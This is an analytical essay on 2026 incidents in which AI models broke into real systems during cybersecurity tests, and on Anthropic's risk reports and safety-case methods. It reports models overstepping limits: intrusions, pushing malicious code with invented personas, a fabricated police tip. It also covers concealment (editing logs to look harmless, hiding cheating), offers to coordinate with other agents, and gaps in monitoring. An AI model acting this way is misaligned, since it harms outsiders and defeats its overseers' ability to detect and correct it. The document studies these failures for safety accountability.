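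ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also claimed its safety checks had worked as intended. This interpretive defence is weak because, according to Google, the only check that worked was the model's own decision to stop, which it made after entering the systems. Google did fulfil its most urgent duty by telling the victims and the authorities. But people who rely on Google's safety claims also had an interest in knowing, and they found out only because a newspaper asked.

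### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the internet access was unintentional and blames "human oversight" for the choice of name. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but it says the real domain in this case was not widely known and the check missed it. It also warns that new domains can appear after a test has been designed.

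An outside expert quoted by The Record objected that these explanations imply three different causes: a failed process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. The unavoidable limitation is the least convincing, because anyone can look up whether even an obscure domain exists. If the domain was registered after Irregular built the test, the company could have said so.

Irregular also claims that all the developers' disclosures concern the same issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". That fits the attack by Opus 4.7, OpenAI's case and at least one of Google's, but not Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario and only one depended on the shared name. The incidents' common cause was the open connection. Calling them one issue suggests that the problem was an unlucky choice of name, when several tests were badly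 sealed.

Irregular concludes that the shared-name incident shows nothing "particularly notable" about any specific model, because the real site had poor security and most frontier models could have exploited it. Poor security explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying the company as real.

The company says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Incidents that are so rare and appear so late are hard to spot, but Irregular also says it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At that rate, a tester that ran 5,000 simulations for each of ten models could expect up to five incidents.

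### Would containment have been enough?

Anthropic argued in July that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test. On this view, Claude attacked real companies because it had good reason to think they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic still believed the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

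That is almost certainly true, since a model can't break into a company it can't reach, but it is little evidence of how safe the model is. The risk to outsiders is the chance that containment fails multiplied by the chance that the model then does something harmful, so perfect containment would make the risk zero however reckless the model was. Anthropic's containment was far from perfect. The company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

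Anthropic also argued that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks. It later tested this and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have stopped all three of the incidents disclosed in July, and the filters in its coding product would have stopped two. This assurance doesn't cover some of Anthropic's partners, who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. On 31 August the company was still writing rules for them.

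### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) inadvertently tested the second factor, what a model does when nothing contains it. In late July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

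Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol in one of 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

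AISI's rate of one in five is far higher than Anthropic's, whose search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. The two rates can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test, including some in which the model had no reason to look for a way out, while AISI's covers one very hard exercise. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

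Even so, AISI's result counts against Anthropic's July explanation. Anthropic had thought Claude would probably have stayed offline if its instructions had clearly set out which systems were in scope. In AISI's test, nobody had left a connection open by mistake. The instructions also named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI's post about the incident.

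AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and in some runs an error in the instructions led them to believe that there was no permitted solution. It also conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real.

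### Questions from Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, sent Anthropic questions on 10 August, and the company replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and complained that Anthropic had not released its logs. He said the company had not told him how often the models it uses internally had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

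Casar also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support his point, since the earliest of the three happened in April and Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic called this a "proactive review", which is fair because nobody forced it to search, but its routine monitoring had missed the intrusions for up to three months.

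He objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the claim about production safeguards without the logs. Anthropic's later tests gave more detail about which safeguards would have worked, but the company ran them itself.

Casar set a deadline of 15 September. On 9 September, Anthropic published a long alignment assessment that met some of his demands. It included a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and the results of experiments that the August reply had only mentioned. It also revealed that there had been more than three incidents.

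### The fourth incident

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during another of Irregular's tests, after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic's July search missed this breach because the AI agents used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while gathering material for METR, which had investigated OpenAI's breach.

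Anthropic's post of 31 August discusses the three known incidents at length but doesn't mention the overlooked transcripts. The company may still have been examining them, but readers would have assumed that the July search was complete.

Anthropic also announced that METR had agreed to independently investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave its outside investigators, who spent six days on its premises and studied a period OpenAI had chosen.

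### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In the assessment, Anthropic largely withdrew the July explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, or willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

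The evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise such evidence, but during the incident Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged it in only about 1% of its steps.

To test whether Mythos 5 had been reckless, Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It took the harmful route in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. If the model had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, as Anthropic had argued in July, weakening that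 belief should have made more difference. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing by the original route.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal and check their test environments, confirm that every task has a solution, and monitor each run as it happens. It also asks them to give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into replays of the incident. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The incident ran to nearly 1,900 steps, so an instruction at the beginning may have little effect by the end. But the model had already begun its attack in these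 replays, and an early instruction might have kept it from starting.

The research model's good behaviour also looks less impressive than it did in July, when Anthropic cited it as grounds for "cautious optimism". In replays from the point where the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten steps carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 steps, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Google's statement that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases needs the same kind of check, which nobody can do without the transcripts or even the name of the model.

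Anthropic also revised its account of the damage. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic called the lower rate concerning too, but warned that simulation results may not carry over to real systems. It found no single root cause. In August it had suspected flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and disclosed that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such tasks as false alarms.

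The assessment is much more self-critical than anything Meta or Google published. Its main weakness is that it omits the AISI incident, which Anthropic had set aside for later analysis. Anthropic wrote that it had found no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight, but this applies only to the four incidents in Irregular's tests. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and left public messages offering to work with other agents. If Anthropic had included that test, it would have had to note an exception to both findings.

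### A search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and, according to Anthropic, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

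Finding all four known cases is a useful check on the search, but four is a small sample. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. Using Claude as the reviewer adds uncertainty because a model's reasoning might mislead it. Anthropic found that one set of its new chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments led them to treat its environment as simulated. The wider search caught that incident but could have missed others with equally persuasive reasoning.

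### The false police tip

Less than three weeks after publishing that assurance, Anthropic discovered another case. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. During an automated test on randomly selected websites, the model came to a page with a form for witnesses. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police*, it claimed to have seen someone who matched a suspect's description, although the page contained no such description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

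A spam filter caught the model's false homicide tip before it reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the case on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip does not strictly contradict the September assurance. Anthropic had ruled out other cases of "similar or worse severity", and a false message in a spam folder did less damage than a break-in. But the company measured severity by its own standard, and a fabricated witness statement in a murder case could have done serious harm if the filter had let it through. The late discovery also shows that Anthropic's search either left out this transcript or failed to bring it to anyone's attention. A test that requires the model to visit websites would show signs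 of internet access whether or not the model misbehaved, so the first scan could not have distinguished this run from thousands of harmless ones.

The case is harder to reconcile with another statement in the assessment, that such misalignment would probably not appear in everyday use, when Claude has not been told to carry out a cyber-attack. Nobody had instructed Haiku 4.5 to attack anything. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, make purchases or submit anything that could have destructive consequences, but did not expressly forbid filling in forms. However, this was a test rather than a customer's request, and inventing text for a form is a different fault from explaining away evidence during an attack. The behaviour still resembles recklessness, because the model completed a routine task without regard for who would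 receive the result.

Anthropic's response in October was more cautious than its first one in July. It told the White House and the affected organisations about this and other unintended actions, and promised to report new cases as it found them. It acknowledged that the impact had been limited but said it did not want to play down the findings, because the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more powerful.

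## Anthropic's risk reports: estimates raised and corrected

Two weeks after disclosing its first three breaches, Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models. It did so in a risk report, a periodic document in which the company estimates the catastrophic risks from its models and argues for each estimate. In the same report, it corrected an estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons that it had published in February. Both ratings rose from "very low" to "low", but for different reasons.

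### The pilot and METR's doubt

In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot risk report on the models it had deployed by that summer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of these models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the argument rested on three general claims about Claude Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when testers told it to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

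METR (2025) reviewed the pilot, including passages that Anthropic (2025) withheld from the public, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main doubt was about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning (roughly, reasoning that a model does not put into words). METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of this without Anthropic's tests making it obvious. It considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, and the doubt only slightly reduced its confidence that the risk was low. METR also recommended more tests and better tracking of incidents.

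### Four claims about Opus 4.6

By February 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold at which its policy required a written case about misalignment, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was becoming difficult to establish with confidence. It had therefore promised to write such cases anyway.

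In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, the company makes four claims:

- A model trained with its current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
- Its alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios, study of the model's inner workings and monitoring of early use, found no evidence of such goals.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
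- The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while monitoring and security controls are in place.

Anthropic believes that none of the first three claims alone rules out dangerous goals, but that together they make such goals very unlikely. The fourth claim supports its safeguards against the remaining risk, which comes mainly from a model that misbehaves only in certain situations. Anthropic admits that its case against that kind of misalignment is weaker.

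The claim about training methods rests partly on experience with earlier Claude models, which people had used widely without seeing warning signs. Opus 4.6 closely resembled its predecessor. Anthropic cautions that this reasoning does not extend to all its future models, because it depends on having a similar and not much weaker model to compare with. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 score its training environments from 0 to 100 for how strongly they might encourage a model to seek power. Opus 4.5 failed to score a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18.

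The four claims partly depend on one another. An assessment that finds no problems is good evidence only if the model cannot deceive the people checking it, and the same condition applies to the clean record of earlier models. If Anthropic is wrong about what its models can hide, much of its other evidence is also weaker.

METR also reviewed this report. According to METR (2026), Anthropic applies the general claims to eight specific pathways to catastrophe, naming the mitigating factors for each and estimating their strength. The pathways include a model sabotaging safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers and operating there on its own.

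### Ratings in February and August

Later in February, Anthropic published the first report to cover all its models and four kinds of catastrophic risk. The comparison below takes the February ratings from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and the August ratings from descriptions in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
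|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible (since corrected to low) | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Anthropic had signaled the rise in misalignment risk in April, when it assessed Mythos Preview, a large step up from Opus 4.6. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

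Anthropic's wording is less precise than the table suggests. In February it rated three of the four risks "very low", but wrote below the ratings that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". rud.is describes the rating for automated research as having stayed at "low", which suggests that either Anthropic raised it between the two reports or rud.is lost track of it.

The definition of the sabotage threat also changed. In February, it included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but the August version excludes honest mistakes, according to thezvi. A narrower threat should carry less risk, other things being equal, so the real increase may have been larger than the one-word change in the rating implies.

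### The August argument in terms

Anthropic made its misalignment argument much more formal in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) works through the structure. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misalignment in its two most capable models, after subtracting the harm that safeguards prevent. The models are Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. The total has three parts:

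total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through any other route + risk from misalignment that someone caused on purpose

Anthropic then divides the risk through the eight pathways by kind of misalignment. Some kinds are already known. An unknown kind could be pervasive, appearing in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is a product:

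risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
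| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with expected harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the important dangers, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Most of the other claims rely on it. Several of the low ratings depend on Anthropic having seen no sign of a problem, which is reassuring only if Anthropic would have been able to see one.

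Some invented numbers show how much depends on Claim 1. Count harm as a fraction of one catastrophe, and suppose that the terms are as follows:

- Known misalignment: 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- Unknown pervasive misalignment: 0.001 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.0005
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment: 0.01 (the two terms combined) × 0.1 = 0.001

The total is 0.0025, or 1 in 400. If the models can act covertly, monitoring prevents nothing, so the last term in each row becomes 1. The clean test results are also weaker evidence in that case, so this example raises the chance of pervasive misalignment from 0.001 to 0.01. Each row then comes to 0.01 and the total to 0.03, twelve times the original figure. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false should therefore put the risk at about 0.005, double the original figure.

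Anthropic concedes that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 did, thezvi notes. Its evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly when testers ask them to reason without leaving traces, disguise their actions or misbehave selectively. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with covert abilities might recognise these tests and hold back.

Two other Anthropic disclosures add to that worry. The company accidentally let models' written reasoning influence their rewards in about 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's safety-case proposal advised against this because models can learn to hide their intentions. Anthropic believed the error had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no evidence that the model's stated reasoning had become less faithful.

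In an experiment, Anthropic also trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward above all. That version cheated significantly less when the task looked like a test for cheating, and when told that someone would check, it often tried to hide what it had done. But it seemed well behaved in situations where it had no notion of a reward or grader, which supports Anthropic's claim that severe misalignment doesn't easily spread to everything a model does.

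### Why the misalignment rating rose

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for raising its risk rating. The company had become less certain, citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

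The breaches left most of the argument intact. They added examples of known misalignment, but Anthropic had already rated the chance of such misalignment "high". The models in Irregular's tests didn't carry out a secret plan, and their transcripts recorded what they did. The breaches also weren't clear cases of any of the eight pathways, which mostly concern sabotage of AI development and governments.

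The breaches did cast doubt on the claim that Anthropic would notice a model trying to cause harm. Claim 5 assumes that such a model would probably try many times, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, and that Anthropic would detect at least one and then act. Both thezvi and Casar object that Anthropic's monitoring had missed the breaches.

Anthropic can answer that this part of Claim 5 is about its own staff's use of Claude, which it monitors differently from contractors' tests. The monitoring it describes is substantial but patchy. One monitor reads a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents. If it selected each action independently, it would have a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten harmful actions, but only a 25% chance of reading a single harmful action. A second stage filters out false alarms, but in two of Anthropic's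 tests it also discarded most of the real problems. If it discarded half of them, the chance of catching at least one of ten would fall to 74%. Other monitors raise these figures, but some internal use has no such monitoring. In one incident, unmonitored agents with access to very sensitive resources were discovered only because one of them accidentally deleted other people's jobs.

It was reasonable for Anthropic to raise the rating without abandoning its argument. Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, a developer can keep the same estimate of the risk assuming its argument is sound, but raise its total estimate because the argument is now more likely to be flawed. Anthropic also acknowledged that the Hugging Face breach made it less confident in part of Claim 3, that severe misalignment would not arise without someone deliberately training for it.

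But Anthropic's remark that the arguments still supported "very low" is hard to reconcile with its own formula, which adds separate risks together. Anthropic rated one of them, the risk from engineered misalignment, "low", so the total must be at least "low" whatever happened in the cyber tests, as thezvi points out. "Very low" could still describe the risk through the eight pathways alone, but a reader who wants to know the danger from misaligned models needs the total.

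Anthropic also published the higher rating before it had reviewed the transcripts of AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 edited a record of its earlier activity to look harmless. Because people discovered this attempt at concealment, it doesn't disprove Claim 1, which is about ability, but it is relevant to whether the model would use such an ability if it had one.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic corrected the weapons rating because of a gap in its safeguards. Since May 2025, the company has protected its more capable models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with them.

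A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous request. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even someone with a basic technical background who wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

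These facts contradict the February report, in which Anthropic listed "real-time classifier guards" and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the safeguards for its more capable models. Tens of thousands of people had an unintended exemption at the time. Anthropic now says the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the risk at the time was low rather than very low.

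The February estimate of how well the classifiers resist attack may have been accurate, but it did not cover the danger from people whose requests never reached the classifiers. This omission is the same kind of error as leaving floods out of a reactor assessment.

To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get dangerous answers so that Anthropic can fix the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a few that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because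 most conversations were short.

This review is weakest on red-teaming. By Anthropic's account, a red-teaming job would have suited someone who wanted dangerous answers, because the work involved asking for them. Reviewers read 30 of the 378 conversations and found them harmless, but at 95% confidence, up to about 35 of the others could still be harmful. A small team could have read the other 348 in a few days.

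Still, Anthropic was right to correct the rating even though it found no victims, because a risk estimate should describe what could have happened given the safeguards in place. Anthropic also treated the error as evidence about its assessments in general, writing that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Downer accuses nuclear regulators of avoiding this inference. thezvi goes further, arguing that the error makes a "very low" rating harder to defend for misalignment too.

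Another failure on the same platforms supports him. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that nobody had taken the model's weights or accessed customers' data.

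### What "low" changed

Until 2026, a higher level of risk could in principle have obliged Anthropic to stop training or deploying a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that unconditional promise. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

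Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It has kept some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. In April it also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not require it to pause.

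Under this policy, a change from "very low" to "low" does not trigger any action. For misalignment, Anthropic itself plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its reports. The industry recommendation is for "a strong argument" that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and it doesn't mention ratings. In February, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its work to society outweighed the risks, and it reached the same conclusion in August, when its risk ratings were higher.

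Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally. The new rating may be the reason, but thezvi suggests several other explanations, including that Anthropic built the model for internal work. Not releasing the model does little to reduce misalignment risk, which Anthropic says applies most in the near term to models used heavily within AI companies. Anthropic addressed that risk more directly by reviewing Model 2 before using it internally and by using it first in places with better controls.

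Version 3 also lets Anthropic redefine its capability thresholds. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic says the change tracks the danger better, and thezvi thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario. But he wants developers to honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it was harmless, because otherwise they will find reasons to excuse each crossing as a release approaches.

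GovAI, a research organisation, mildly sides with the company in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, which makes trust its central principle.

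### Candour without a test

The August report earned that trust in one respect, because Anthropic disclosed the filter gap, the training errors and the existence of Model 2. Outsiders would probably never have discovered much of this. thezvi had been sceptical of the reports and now says he was wrong. He considers the failures bad news but no worse than he would have expected, and thinks it much better to hear about them. The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that hid such failures could have kept "very low" in both rows of its table, so Anthropic's higher rating does not necessarily mean that its models are more dangerous than other companies'.

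However, outsiders have little means of checking the ratings. METR had reviewed the pilot and the report on Opus 4.6. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has had the power to request an outside review of the risk reports, but it did not request one in August. In its policy, Anthropic promises such a review once a model can automate or dramatically speed up the company's research, a threshold it says it has not reached.

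Anthropic instead published a review by Mythos 5, one of the models whose risk it was assessing. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. It wrote that the misalignment section was largely faithful, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without fully addressing them. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the criticisms, but a favourable verdict from a possibly misaligned model is weak evidence that the model is aligned, and outsiders still can't see the redacted incident.

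The model's review also revealed that senior people at Anthropic had argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating. That disagreement is probably healthy, but it confirms that the outcome depended on judgement. thezvi complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" are not strictly defined, and is himself inclined to choose "medium". Another year with the same models in which nothing terrible happened would not prove either him or Anthropic wrong.

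Anthropic could make its risk estimates more precise, as it already does for novel weapons. It estimates a 1–10% chance that a given hostile group attempts to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. For ten such groups, multiplying the low ends gives one catastrophe in 20,000 per decade and multiplying the high ends gives one in 50, which match the limits thezvi quotes from the report. The upper limit is 400 times the lower one, and thezvi thinks even the upper limit is too low. But he can say which of the three figures he disputes and why, which he can't do with a rating that moved from "very low" to "low".

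## How to tell a justified revision from an excuse

A developer whose claim has failed nearly always changes the claim, its account of what the claim covered, or the system. Some of these changes are good engineering, and others only protect the old conclusion. Scientists face the same choice when an experiment contradicts a theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought they could save the theory by changing one of the assumptions around it, but only if the new version predicted something new. *Science as Successful Prediction*, an extract from his work, states the condition that the revision "leads to the discovery of novel facts".

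In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where to look, and found Neptune. They later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody found the planet they proposed, Vulcan. Both revisions were testable. Lakatos required this of every revision, and he also required that the new predictions come true at least some of the time. He called a line of research "degenerating" if its revisions only explained away bad results.

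Explanations of AI incidents can meet this standard. Anthropic's July explanation was that Claude had mistaken real companies for part of an exercise, which implied that Claude would have stopped if it had seen stronger evidence that they were real. Anthropic tested this, and the result mostly contradicted the explanation. Even so, the explanation was more useful than calling an incident an "outlier", which predicts nothing until someone says how rare such incidents should be.

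Lakatos wanted a revised scientific theory to predict more than the old one, but a developer can responsibly revise a safety claim to cover less. A robotaxi company that can no longer vouch for its cars' safety near schools may withdraw that part of its claim, provided it also keeps the cars away from schools. If it narrows the claim but keeps driving the same routes, the revision is an excuse.

### Writing down the doubts

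Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and reviewing safety cases that comes from work on critical software, such as aircraft controls. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how the method handles doubt. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any step of the argument, and the claim it affects then counts as unsupported, however good its evidence looks. A doubt that makes a specific objection is called a defeater. The developer can show that the defeater is wrong, or accept it and change the argument and perhaps the system. If the flaw is insignificant, the developer can instead record it as a residual doubt.

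A developer that chooses the last option must show that the risk from having misjudged the doubt is below a set threshold. It must also consider how such doubts add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of code-checking tool warnings that need manual review, where ten "might be OK, but not 100". A company that repeatedly dismisses incidents as minor should likewise have to assess their combined risk.

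*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes between rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Developers often answer an undercutting defeater as if it were a rebutting one. For example, critics point out that a test left out long conversations or contractors, and the company replies that nobody has shown any harm. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the claim counts as unsupported until the developer answers the doubt, so that reply doesn't help.

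Long arguments need very strong premises. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that a model could not help with cyber-attacks. That part had seven components, and they needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each, their confidence in the conclusion would have been only 70%. They note that several separate arguments for the same claim might ease the problem.

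Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that deleting part of an argument raises the confidence calculated this way, because there is less to doubt. A reactor assessor who forgot about floods would get a higher figure than one who included them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the figures to compare arguments and give little weight to their absolute values. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, the proportion of listed defeaters that the developer has resolved, such as eight out of ten. This shows how much is still open, but a developer could improve its score by listing trivial doubts that are easy to resolve.

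### Measurements chosen in advance

Safety performance indicators can reveal problems that nobody foresaw and that reviewers therefore could not have written down as doubts. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to use them. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement and a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A camera's 1% failure rate is not an indicator by itself, because its importance depends on what the other sensors detect.

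*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that claims can also be false while every indicator looks fine. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to use "leading" indicators, such as how often an emergency system switches on unexpectedly, as well as "lagging" ones, such as crash counts, which measure harm after it happens. Waymo's crash rate hardly reflects illegal passes of school buses, but the number of passes per 1,000 stopped buses would have revealed the fault directly.

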